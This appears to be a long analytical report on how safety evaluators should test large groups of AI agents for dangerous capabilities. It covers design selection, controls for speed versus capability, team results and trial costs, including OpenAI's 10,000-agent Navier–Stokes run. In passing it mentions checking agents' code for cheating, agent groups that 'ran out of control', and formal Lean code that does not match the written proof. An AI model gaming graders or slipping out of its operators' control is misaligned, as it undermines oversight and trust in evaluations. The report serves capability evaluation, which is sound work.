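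The agents had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They were given the 835-page manual but not the source code, the original program, its tests or internet access. Cursor graded the result with millions of database queries whose correct answers it knew. It didn't tell the agents about this test, and staff read through the code afterwards to look for cheating.

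The new design is a hierarchy. Planners divide the goal into parts and may hand a part to another planner, but only workers write code, and they do no planning. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than working in parallel. A single agent on a long task either loses track of the goal or does the details badly, because it has to keep both in its context.

The old version failed in ways a small group might never have revealed. Planners that didn't know about each other built the same component twice, and those that did kept undoing each other's changes. When two workers' edits conflicted, a worker either overwrote the other's work or gave up its own. Files that every agent needed grew until they were slow to process and caused constant conflicts. Agents had also learned from working with people to leave the core of a program alone, even when it needed to change.

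Cursor dealt with these problems one at a time. Planners must now make sure that no question is decided in two parts of the project, and they record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral third agent resolves conflicts between edits. When a worker reports an oversized file, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. An agent may also deliberately change the core code in a way that breaks other parts of the program, if it leaves a comment explaining why. Those parts then fail to build, and the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt their code.

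Cursor combines several kinds of reviewer to check work. Some see a worker's full record, some see only its output, and some see only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers that run on different models, because copies of one model may miss the same mistakes. Agents also keep a shared folder of lessons, and every new agent reads the folder's index when it starts.

After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the test, depending on the models used, while the old version passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version later reached 100%. With the model Grok 4.5, Cursor stopped the old version within two hours. By then it had produced more than 70,000 edit collisions, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new version's full four hours. The file with the most collisions had 7,771, involving 1,173 agents. The old version also saved changes about 70 times as fast as the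 new one, so counting saved changes would have made the worse system look better.

The scores alone would not have shown all of this. With one combination of models, both versions eventually passed the whole test, but the old version needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

Costs for the new version ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for everything, and its workers alone cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and Composer 2.5, a much cheaper model, wrote the code for $411. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research, where a strong model helped slightly more among the workers than as coordinator. Perhaps a planner that works from a detailed manual can write instructions precise enough for a weak worker, which is harder when nobody knows where the answer is. Testing copies of one model does not measure what an attacker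 could achieve by mixing models.

This is good evidence that a redesign can fix a failing large group, but it is weak evidence on whether the group beats a single agent, because Cursor compared the new version only with the old one. The old version had also struggled with this task before, so the new design may suit this task better than others. Cursor had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it when its groups ran out of control, apparently because that model takes emphatic wording more literally. An evaluator who recorded those runs as failures would have mistaken a problem with the instructions for a limit of the model.

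### Finding a good design on a limited budget

Nobody can try every design with a thousand agents. A practical alternative is to test many designs with a small budget for each, drop the weak ones and spend more on the rest. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method, called successive halving, to choose training settings.

Each trial also needs a sound design. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist that its researchers follow when they try to bring out a model's full ability. The checklist includes a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study and precautions against test material leaking into development. The institute notes that better elicitation can improve results as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Its elicitation methods include groups of copies that criticise or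 debate each other.

The first step is to describe the attacker. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in skill and in the computing they can pay for, which affects whether they could run a group of agents. The description of the attacker determines the largest group to consider and how much expert effort to put into designing it.

The evaluators then list candidate structures. A sensible list has six: independent attempts as the baseline, a coordinator with workers, a group of peers, a layered hierarchy, the model's own delegation with its default limit raised, and agents left to organise themselves. Adding a second version of two of these, for example with separate reviewers, could bring the total to eight.

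They also need separate sets of tasks for development and the final test. The development tasks should divide into parts about as easily as the final ones, since a design chosen on financial research could be the worst choice for something like PlanCraft. Nobody who adjusts the designs should see the final tasks. Even if no information leaks, the winning design needs to be tested on new tasks, because luck has usually raised its score on the tasks used to choose it. If eight designs each have a true success rate of 50% and attempt 40 tasks, the best of them will score about 61% on average.

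The next step is a short pilot to find and repair gross failures before any design is dropped, because a design may fail for reasons unrelated to how it organises the copies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. A similar fault in one design's harness could easily decide which design is chosen. Each design should also get the same amount of repair work. Otherwise, the evaluators' favourite could win because they spent longer on it.

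The elimination rounds could look like this, if every agent works for one hour on each task:

| Round | Designs | Agents in each group | Development tasks | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 2 | 160 | 10 | 3,200 |

This takes 9,600 agent-hours. Running all eight designs with 1,000 agents on ten tasks would take 80,000. Within each round, every design should get the same total number of tokens, including those used for messages. Otherwise a design whose agents send many messages, like Kim and colleagues' hybrid, could win by using more computing.

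The later rounds have fewer tasks, so luck is more likely to decide them. Suppose one design has a true success rate of 60% and another 40%, and that their results are independent. The better design will tie or lose about 4% of the time with 40 tasks, 13% with 20 and 24% with ten. If the budget allows, taking both finalists into the full-sized test is safer than choosing between them on ten tasks.

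A low average score is also a poor reason to drop a design from a safety test, because one dangerous task may matter more than all the others. In the experiment by Sander and colleagues, a group of seven did worse on average than a group of five but solved two tasks that no smaller group had solved. Such a design deserves another round of testing. But a single agent might have solved the same two tasks with a few more attempts, so the evaluators should first check whether independent copies with the same budget can solve them.

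Testers should keep a log of every design they try, with its instructions, model version, number of agents, tokens used, result on each task and the reason for dropping it. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative as well as positive results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Readers of a safety case can also use the log to check whether "no group succeeded" refers to eight serious designs or one design tried eight times. How long to keep trying designs depends on what the safety case claims.

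### When the best design changes with size

The weak point of this procedure is the first round, which drops half the designs after testing them with ten agents. This works only if the dropped designs would also have lost with a thousand.

A simple calculation shows how that can go wrong. Suppose every agent writes a 200-token summary in each round of work. In a group of ten peers, each agent reads 1,800 tokens per round, which is easily manageable. With 1,000 peers, each reads about 200,000 tokens per round, or a million after five rounds. A single coordinator with 1,000 workers has the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of retrieving details from long conversations drops from 91.5% for texts of 256,000–512,000 tokens to 73.8% for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. In a layered hierarchy where each coordinator has ten subordinates, no coordinator reads more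 than 2,000 tokens per round. With only ten agents, however, extra layers just add delay, so the first round of testing might well eliminate the one design that could still work at full size.

Published experiments confirm that the number of agents affects performance, but they cover only small groups. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peers running Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Sander and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 29.6% of command-line tasks alone, 34.1% in a group of three, 34.8% in a group of five and 31.5% in a group of seven. But as groups grew, the number of runs cut off by the time limit rose from about 3 to 50 out of 89 tasks, so a longer limit might have put seven agents ahead. The weaker GPT-5-nano stayed at around 10% at every group size, so testing designs with a cheap model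 may not show how they rank with a strong one.

Cursor's experience is the best evidence for testing with large groups. Its old version relied on Git, the standard tool programmers use to combine their changes. Git locks shared data while one change goes through, which is fine for a few agents but unworkable for hundreds, so Cursor had to write a replacement. A trial with ten agents would not have shown the need for one. In favour of small trials, Lin thinks separating planners from workers helps even on moderately sized tasks, so that part of the design might do best in a trial of any size. But the system for handling collisions between agents would probably look like wasted effort until the group was large.

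Evaluators can reduce the risk by calculating how many messages each agent would have to read at full size and ruling out designs where that number is clearly too high. They can also keep at least one layered design in every round, whatever its early scores. They can test the shared files and message channels separately, using simple programs that replay recorded edits as fast as a thousand agents would make them. This costs almost nothing because no model is running. They can also compare the rankings from one round to the next. If the order changes between 10 agents and 40, evaluators have little reason to expect it to hold at 1,000.

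A more direct check is to bring back one design that lost in the first round and run it at full size alongside the finalists. On ten tasks this adds 10,000 agent-hours, slightly more than all three elimination rounds together. If the design loses again, that is some evidence that the early rounds ranked the designs correctly. If it wins, the evaluators can't assume they have found the best design, because the other three they dropped in that round may be better too.

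## Whether a larger group achieves more or only finishes sooner

When a group of agents beats a single agent, the group may have done something the single agent can't do, or it may only have finished sooner. An inability argument depends on which it was. If groups are only quicker, an evaluator could learn what a thousand agents can do by running one agent for a very long time, but that test would miss any result that only a group can reach. Published comparisons often leave this open because the group had more time or computing than the single agent.

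### Equal hours or equal tokens

In a matched-time comparison, every configuration gets the same number of hours on the clock. In a matched-compute comparison, every configuration gets the same total tokens, or the same amount of money. The same data can favour the group under one and the single agent under the other. In this invented example, agents search a large program for security flaws, and each agent uses a million tokens per hour:

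| Configuration | Hours | Total tokens | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 1 million | 8 |
| One agent | 10 | 10 million | 50 |
| Ten agents | 1 | 10 million | 40 |

After one hour, the group has found 40 flaws and the single agent has found 8. After each has used ten million tokens, the single agent has found 50 and the group 40, because the group spent some of its tokens on messages and found some flaws twice.

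Neither comparison shows whether the group can find flaws that the single agent would never find. To learn that, the evaluators would have to run each until it stops finding new flaws. Suppose the single agent stops at 60. If the group also stops at 60, it only finished sooner. If it gets to 75, it achieved more than one agent could, although ten agents that never communicate might also find 75 between them.

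Time matters most when a defender can respond. An intruder in a company's network has until somebody notices, and an attacker who studies a newly published security fix has until customers install it. Either might pay a hundred times as much for a result that arrives in time. A patient attacker cares more about money. Someone who searches a copy of a program on rented computers alerts nobody and can take months, so the cheapest method is best, which in the example is the single agent. Most attackers have some limit on both time and money, so the evaluator should look for the highest score that any configuration reaches within both limits.

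Speed alone is a concern in AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the model's research ability partly by whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own development. A group that only finishes sooner could still contribute to that doubling. Understanding AI adds that faster research produces a more capable next model. Brown doubts that groups of agents will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he didn't rule out three times.

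### What Anthropic measured

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared a single agent with several kinds of group on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web:

| Configuration | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Five peers, one of them the lead | 5 million (1 million each) | 85.4% |
| A coordinator that waits for its subagents | None for the coordinator | 88.5% |

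The team of five needed only 20% of the single agent's time. Its score was 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a small lead because a score on 1,266 questions has a standard error of about one point. The table gives the team half the single agent's token limit, but by Anthropic's count of the tokens actually used, the groups used more than the single agent. The team was therefore faster but more expensive.

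The coordinator's 88.5% is probably not luck. Anthropic reported a similar gap for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a group scoring 86.57% and a single agent 83.73%. But the coordinator had no token limit, and the single agent's score generally rose when its limit was raised. A single agent with more tokens might have closed some of the gap.

Anthropic calculated the times by dividing each agent's tokens by fixed processing speeds and adding the time that tools took to run, so that a slow server wouldn't distort the comparison. Evaluators who want to know whether an attack would outpace the defenders also need the actual elapsed time, including any queueing caused by running a thousand agents at once.

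The speed gain depended heavily on difficulty. The team of five was no faster than one agent on questions that earlier Claude models had always answered correctly, but it was typically about three times as fast on questions those models got right less than half the time. Dangerous tasks are usually hard for the model, so an average over easy and hard questions could badly underestimate how much time a group saves an attacker.

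Anthropic's programming results better support the view that a larger group only finishes sooner. In ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they can run but not read. Anthropic used 166 of the 200 programs and graded the work after every 100,000 tokens. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens. The scores of all configurations later levelled off and converged.

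*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports nearly the reverse on the same benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams with four or five workers on average scored higher than a single agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, depending on their instructions and on whether the lead agent kept working while the others did. A likely reason is that the single agent stopped early, using its tools only about 20 times while the teams used theirs at least 44 times. Part of a group's benefit may be that it keeps the model working, which better instructions might also do for a single agent.

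Anthropic tested larger groups with Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. After two hours, the group of 100 agents was far ahead of the groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

This comparison gives each group the same amount of time, so in two hours 100 agents can do 200 agent-hours of work and ten agents only 20. Ten agents eventually caught up with 100, which suggests that the other 90 mostly made the work faster. Most of the improvement came from the first nine agents added to a single agent, and the comparison doesn't show whether they also only made the work faster. Ten agents could have beaten one by cooperating, by having ten attempts, or by doing ten times as much work.

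OpenAI has not run even this comparison for its 10,000-agent mathematical result. Brown said he had no evidence that the group needed to be so large, and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit because he thought the model's strength mattered far more.

### Teams that outperformed longer and more numerous single runs

Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (September 2026). They compared teams of agents with the same number of agents working independently, and the teams did much better on some tasks.

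The agents in a team are identical, and nobody assigns them roles. They communicate through a shared folder that holds a log of findings and failures and a record of scores. Each agent has to claim a different approach at the start. It should adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it should keep some variation of its own. The independent agents each have the same budget but never communicate, and only their best result counts.

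Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Each game had six to ten levels, with a fixed number of moves per level. They ran 64 single-agent trials on every game, and 20 trials for each team size.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by at least one independent agent | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
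| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But 33 independent agents would have used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the result.

Results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Teams of five ever solved only four of the 25 games, and two of those, FT09 and LP85, account for about 87% of the teams' lead. The figure of 33 is also unreliable. The published percentages imply that single agents solved each of the other two games exactly once in 64 trials, and one more success on each would have reduced the 33 to about 21.

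LP85 is the only game that teams finished and single agents did not. Teams of five solved it 65% of the time, while a single agent failed in all 64 trials. Those failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6% per attempt. Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time, so the team did better than five agents working alone. But 23 independent agents with that success rate would match the team. A single agent may therefore be able to solve LP85, but only rarely. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so the result concerns one fairly weak model.

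To test whether a single agent just needed more moves, Park and colleagues gave it five times as many on two games, equal to the total for a team of five. On SB26, the team solved the whole game in 15% of trials, five independent agents in about 8%, and the single agent in none. On LP85, the single agent's success rate never exceeded 10% on any level. But when five agents had to share one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse than the single agent on both games.

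The strongest evidence that teams can achieve more comes from a packing problem. Agents write a program that fits irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, and the score is the average share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for up to three hours each, so each setup had 180 agent-hours in total. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent 0.883.

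They then gave 12 single agents up to 72 hours each, and the best reached only 0.891. That allowed up to 864 agent-hours, almost five times as many as all the three-hour teams had together. The teams' higher score is therefore hard to explain as merely finishing sooner. However, these scores come from the best run in each set and are a poor guide to a typical one. The better of two teams of four with up to 72 hours scored 0.910, less than the three-hour record, so luck probably played a part in that record.

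In another task, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best earlier human design was 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour.

Cooperation didn't help on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. At least one of two independent agents solved 62.4% of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7%. Park and colleagues think teams need a reliable way to check partial progress. In the packing problem, agents get a score whenever they submit a program. On many command-line tasks, the available checks cover only some of the requirements, so agents can't be sure which partial solution is worth building on. The comparison also favored the independent agents, which had two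 chances while the team handed in one result.

A Stanford study may fit the same explanation. *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, in The Decoder, reports that a single agent given the same amount of compute almost always did at least as well as five kinds of team on two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the information that agents lose whenever they pass results to each other. The models they tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also older than the training for group work that Brown describes.

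Finding security flaws is more relevant to a safety case. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic report, *Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent Systems* (2026), in which cooperating copies of Claude Mythos Preview found more flaws than independent copies, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the places both groups searched, they needed about the same number of tokens per flaw. Cooperation therefore seems not to have saved a patient attacker any tokens, although it extended the search to places the independent copies had missed.

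### Whether memory explains the gap

Park and colleagues explain the teams' success with a simple model. A task requires m improvements, one after another, and every agent can tell when an improvement works. Let X(i, j) be the time that agent i needs for step j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed the whole sequence. A team finishes each step as soon as one member does, and everyone continues from there:

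time for independent agents = min over i of [X(i, 1) + … + X(i, m)]

time for a team = [min over i of X(i, 1)] + … + [min over i of X(i, m)]

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first step of a task and nine for the second, while another needs nine for the first and one for the second. Each would take ten hours alone, but they can finish in two if they share their progress.

This explains why a team beats the same number of independent agents, but not why it beats one agent with the whole team's budget. In the version of the model that Park and colleagues work out, an agent is as likely to make the next improvement in its hundredth hour as in its first. Five agents then take a fifth as long as one, on average, and use the same number of agent-hours. So one agent with the whole team's budget would have the same chance of finishing as the team. In the experiment, the single agent did far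 worse, which means real agents differ from those in the model.

The most likely difference is that a lone agent gets stuck. At least one of five independent agents completed an early level of LP85 about 72% of the time, which implies a chance of a little over 20% for each. The agent with five times as many moves peaked at 10%. The lower rate may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra moves helped. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar result on a machine-learning task, where the average score of 101 single agents rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

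An agent can get stuck because failed attempts fill its context, because the harness drops a useful detail when it compresses a long history, or because the agent has committed to a bad idea. Memory matters on these games, since a harness that kept earlier reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Park and colleagues used a general-purpose programming tool as their harness, set to its longest context, so a lone agent had as much memory as any team member. But a team of five has five separate contexts and a log that remains when one of them fills up.

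The team's instructions for agents to record failures, keep evidence and try distinct approaches may also have helped, and all of them would be good advice for an agent working alone.

The logs from the packing problem don't answer the question either. In the record-setting team, one agent proposed placing each shape where it touches as many others as possible, but its version was slow. Another agent read the description in the log, wrote a faster version from scratch and made it search more thoroughly. A third improved the scoring rule. The agents clearly built on each other's work, but because they were copies of the same model, a fresh copy that read the same log might have made the same improvements without any teammates running beside it. The best single agent had also tried the idea but didn't get as far in three hours.

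A relay, in which only one agent runs at a time, would test this. Each agent works until its context is nearly full and writes its findings into the same kind of log, and then a fresh copy takes over. If the relay matches the team, the single agent did worse because it lacked memory and fresh starts, and the agents didn't need to work side by side.

The capability counts in a safety case whether a larger group achieves more or only finishes sooner, but which of these is true affects what evaluators have to test. If a relay gets the same results as a large group, evaluators might learn much of what the group can do by giving one agent a better harness, provided they have time to run it.

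### The controls a trial needs

A trial should include one agent with the group's whole token budget. This agent needs good memory tools, and the evaluators should also run it as a relay. They should tell the agent how large its budget is and check that it uses the full amount, since an agent that stops after 20 tool calls hasn't shown what it could do with more.

For very large groups, this control takes too long. A thousand agents that work for five hours use 5,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about seven months. Twenty independent agents could use the same total in ten or eleven days. Running them is a useful substitute, but it doesn't show what one agent would have achieved in seven months.

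The trial also needs a comparison group with the same number of agents, tools and budget, but no communication between agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, two cooperating agents averaged 57.4 points in six hours, while one agent averaged 52.7 in twelve. But the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6 in six hours, so the cooperating pair's higher score does not show a benefit from teamwork. The six-hour scores came from runs planned for twelve hours, so agents that knew they had only six might have done somewhat better.

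If the cooperating agents use more tokens, the evaluators should add independent agents until the totals match. For a task with one solution, they should then take the best of the independent results. When the goal is to find many security flaws, they should count every different flaw that any independent agent found.

Finally, the evaluators should plot the score against both time and tokens, because the result of a single measurement can depend on when they take it. On a set of research and engineering problems in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a single agent led for about the first 24 minutes because the groups had to recruit agents and plan. After 12 hours, groups with two and four recruits scored slightly higher than the single agent (0.192 and 0.198, against 0.185), and a group with eight scored slightly lower (0.181).

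The token curve should use the tokens that agents actually consumed, including those they read, rather than stated budgets. Park and colleagues count only output tokens, which leaves out the tokens agents read in teammates' messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe their compute budgets as constant in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, although the step limits in their earlier paper were unequal.

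Once the curves have flattened, the evaluators can compare the final scores:

| Result | What the group most likely added |
|---|---|
| One agent with the whole budget matches the group | Speed |
| Only a relay with the whole budget matches the group | Memory and fresh starts |
| Only the independent agents match the group | More attempts |
| None of them matches the group | Cooperation |

If the group or the single agent is still improving when the trial ends, the final scores show only which was ahead at that point. Scores can also level off because they have reached the maximum possible. In that case the evaluators need harder tasks, since groups of ten and 1,000 would look equally capable even if they weren't.

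## What a trial with hundreds or thousands of agents costs

Every control adds runs, and with thousands of agents a single run can cost millions of dollars. When OpenAI announced its mathematical result in September 2026, it had not tried a smaller group to see whether all 10,000 agents were necessary, because the experiment was too expensive. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same limit. If they can afford only a few runs and all of them fail, they can conclude little.

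### What goes into the bill

For one task and one configuration, a trial costs roughly

cost = R × (N × T × P + I + S + H + L)

R is the number of repetitions, N the number of agents, T the number of tokens each agent writes, and P the price per token written. The other terms cover the input that agents read (I), the sandboxes, or isolated computers, where they work (S), any physical or human steps (H), and reading the logs afterwards (L). Five tasks cost five times as much as one, and a control group with the same budget doubles the total.

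Agents usually read far more than they write. A model keeps no memory between steps, so each time an agent runs a command, the harness has to give it the whole record of its work again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, then after 100 steps the agent has read about five million tokens to produce a record of 100,000. Providers discount text they have just processed, but they still charge for it.

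A small, well-documented project gives an idea of the costs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote 140 million tokens and read two billion, 14 times as many, and the project cost just under $20,000.

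The programmer Peter Steinberger ran 100 agents for 30 days on his OpenClaw project. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, at a cost of $1.3 million. The average request used about 79,000 tokens, most of which must have been text the agents were rereading. The average price was only about $2 per million tokens, so a total that mixes input and output tokens is a poor guide to cost.

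Sandboxes are comparatively cheap when each agent needs only a small virtual machine. At a hypothetical price of ten cents an hour each, running 10,000 of these machines for 88 hours would cost $88,000. Physical steps can cost much more, even if tokens are cheap, because each laboratory experiment needs materials, staff and days or weeks of waiting.

### Costs that grow faster than the group

Twice as many agents write about twice as many tokens and need twice as many sandboxes. Messages are different, because each new agent both writes more of them and adds a reader for everyone else's. If each of N agents writes m messages of t tokens, and all the others read them, the group reads

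N × (N − 1) × m × t tokens

Ten times as many agents read about a hundred times as many tokens in total. The table assumes that each agent writes 13 million tokens and sends 270 messages, the averages for OpenAI's run. It also assumes, for illustration, 200 tokens per message, $20 per million tokens written and $2 per million tokens read.

| Agents | Cost of everything the agents write | Cost if every agent reads every message | Cost if nine agents read each message |
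|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,600 | $10 | $10 |
| 100 | $26,000 | $1,070 | $97 |
| 1,000 | $260,000 | $108,000 | $970 |
| 10,000 | $2.6 million | $10.8 million | $9,700 |

With ten agents, the cost of reading messages is negligible. With 10,000 agents that all read every message, it is four times the cost of what they write. Such a group couldn't work anyway, because each agent would have to read 540 million tokens of messages. Reading would also cost more than the table shows, because each message stays in the reader's record and the harness supplies it again at every later step.

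A large group therefore needs rules about which agents read what, and the budget has to include the cost of reading with the full number of agents. Conflicting edits can also grow faster than the group, since there are more pairs of agents that can undo each other's work. Cursor's old system must have used many tokens to repair the damage from its 70,000 collisions.

### OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents

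The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of agents produced a proof that it can.

On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that such a fluid can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The work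 on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

That is 13 million tokens per agent. At $20 per million tokens, each agent's output costs $260 and the whole group's costs $2.6 million, not counting input. The $20 is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published what the model costs to run. If the agents read 14 tokens for each one they wrote, as in the compiler project, input would add $3.6 million at $2 per million tokens, or about $360,000 with a 90% discount for repeated text.

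Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, made a similar calculation using the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 300 billion output tokens cost $15 million, and the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives mentioned "millions of dollars" to reporters, which is consistent with both estimates.

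The average of 13 million tokens is rough. The total of 130 billion may include groups that worked on Navier–Stokes and failed, in which case the agents in the successful group wrote fewer than 13 million each on average. They may also have worked for much less than 88 hours. If the 88 hours include the Euler run, as OpenAI's account suggests, at most 38 hours were left after OpenAI moved the other agents to Navier–Stokes.

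The cost of a success should also include the attempts that failed. OpenAI chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes only after seeing the result on the Euler equations, and by then it had already paid for work on the other problems. Across all the problems, the agents used the 300 billion tokens in Willison's calculation, which would cost $6 million at $20 per million tokens.

OpenAI's staff also did some of the work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try a range of approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group received this kind of guidance. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), compared the process to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups. The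 staff also replaced the model with a newer version during the run.

All this is reasonable when the aim is to solve a problem, but it makes the run hard to repeat as an experiment. An evaluator would have to keep the model fixed and write down in advance when staff may step in and what they may pass on. Otherwise, each repetition would use a different configuration.

### When checking the answer takes longer than finding it

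The agents wrote their proof in ordinary mathematical language, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument. But Lean checks only the statement and proof written in Lean, which may not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

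Mathematicians also disagree about how much the result settles. OpenAI's proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole. Many mathematicians care more about the case without an external force.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not recognised the proof. Its rules require a proof to be published in a qualifying outlet, scrutinised for at least two years and generally accepted by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York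 University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

The agents finished in under four days, but experts were still studying their work months later. A trial of a dangerous capability can have the same problem if it produces a new method that only specialists can judge. Evaluators can avoid much of this work by choosing tasks that have a quick, reliable check, but many of the tasks they worry about don't have one.

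A person or a model also has to review what the agents did, if only to rule out cheating. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years. At $2 per million tokens, a model could read all 130 billion output tokens once for $260,000, a tenth of what it cost to generate them.

### Whether the group needed 10,000 agents

According to Understanding AI, Brown suggested that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but this has not been tested. He gives the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit.

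IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report that draws on *Scientific American*, says researchers also haven't adequately measured how long a single agent would take. Brown thinks groups of agents get too much credit because they are new and attract attention. In his view, the model's own ability, and its capacity to work for a long time and explore several approaches, probably mattered more.

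The Euler result gives his view some support, since the same model needed only about 100 agents to settle a well-known open question. But "10% of the credit" is an impression, and it is unclear what would count as measuring it. A weaker model would probably have failed with any number of agents. The strong model working alone at the same speed would have needed between about 40 and 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. The September result depended on both a strong model and many tokens produced in parallel, so any division of the credit is somewhat arbitrary. People writing a safety case need to know whether 1,000 agents, or 100, would also have succeeded.

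A single run with 1,000 agents would have been affordable. If each agent wrote 13 million tokens, the run would cost $260,000 at the illustrative price. Giving the 1,000 agents the same total token budget as the 10,000 would cost $2.6 million and take up to ten times as long. But one run would settle almost nothing. If the 1,000 agents failed where the 10,000 succeeded, the difference could be due to luck.

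A proper comparison needs repetitions at several sizes. With ten runs each, and 13 million tokens per agent, the output would cost:

- $26,000 for groups of 10
- $260,000 for groups of 100
- $2.6 million for groups of 1,000
- $26 million for groups of 10,000

The total is about $29 million, nine-tenths of it for the groups of 10,000 agents. Leaving those groups out reduces the total to $2.9 million, but evaluators then have to predict their result by fitting a curve to the results from smaller groups. The full trial would cost about $72 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price.

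### What a few failed runs can rule out

Suppose a group fails in all n runs of a trial. The usual 95% upper bound on its success rate p is the value at which the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A group with a higher success rate than this would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such trials. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and use the same configuration. These are the bounds for a few trial sizes, with the cost of output at the same illustrative price:

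| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Cost with 1,000 agents | Cost with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $260,000 | $2.6 million |
| 5 | 45% | $1.3 million | $13 million |
| 10 | 26% | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| 59 | 5% | $15 million | $153 million |

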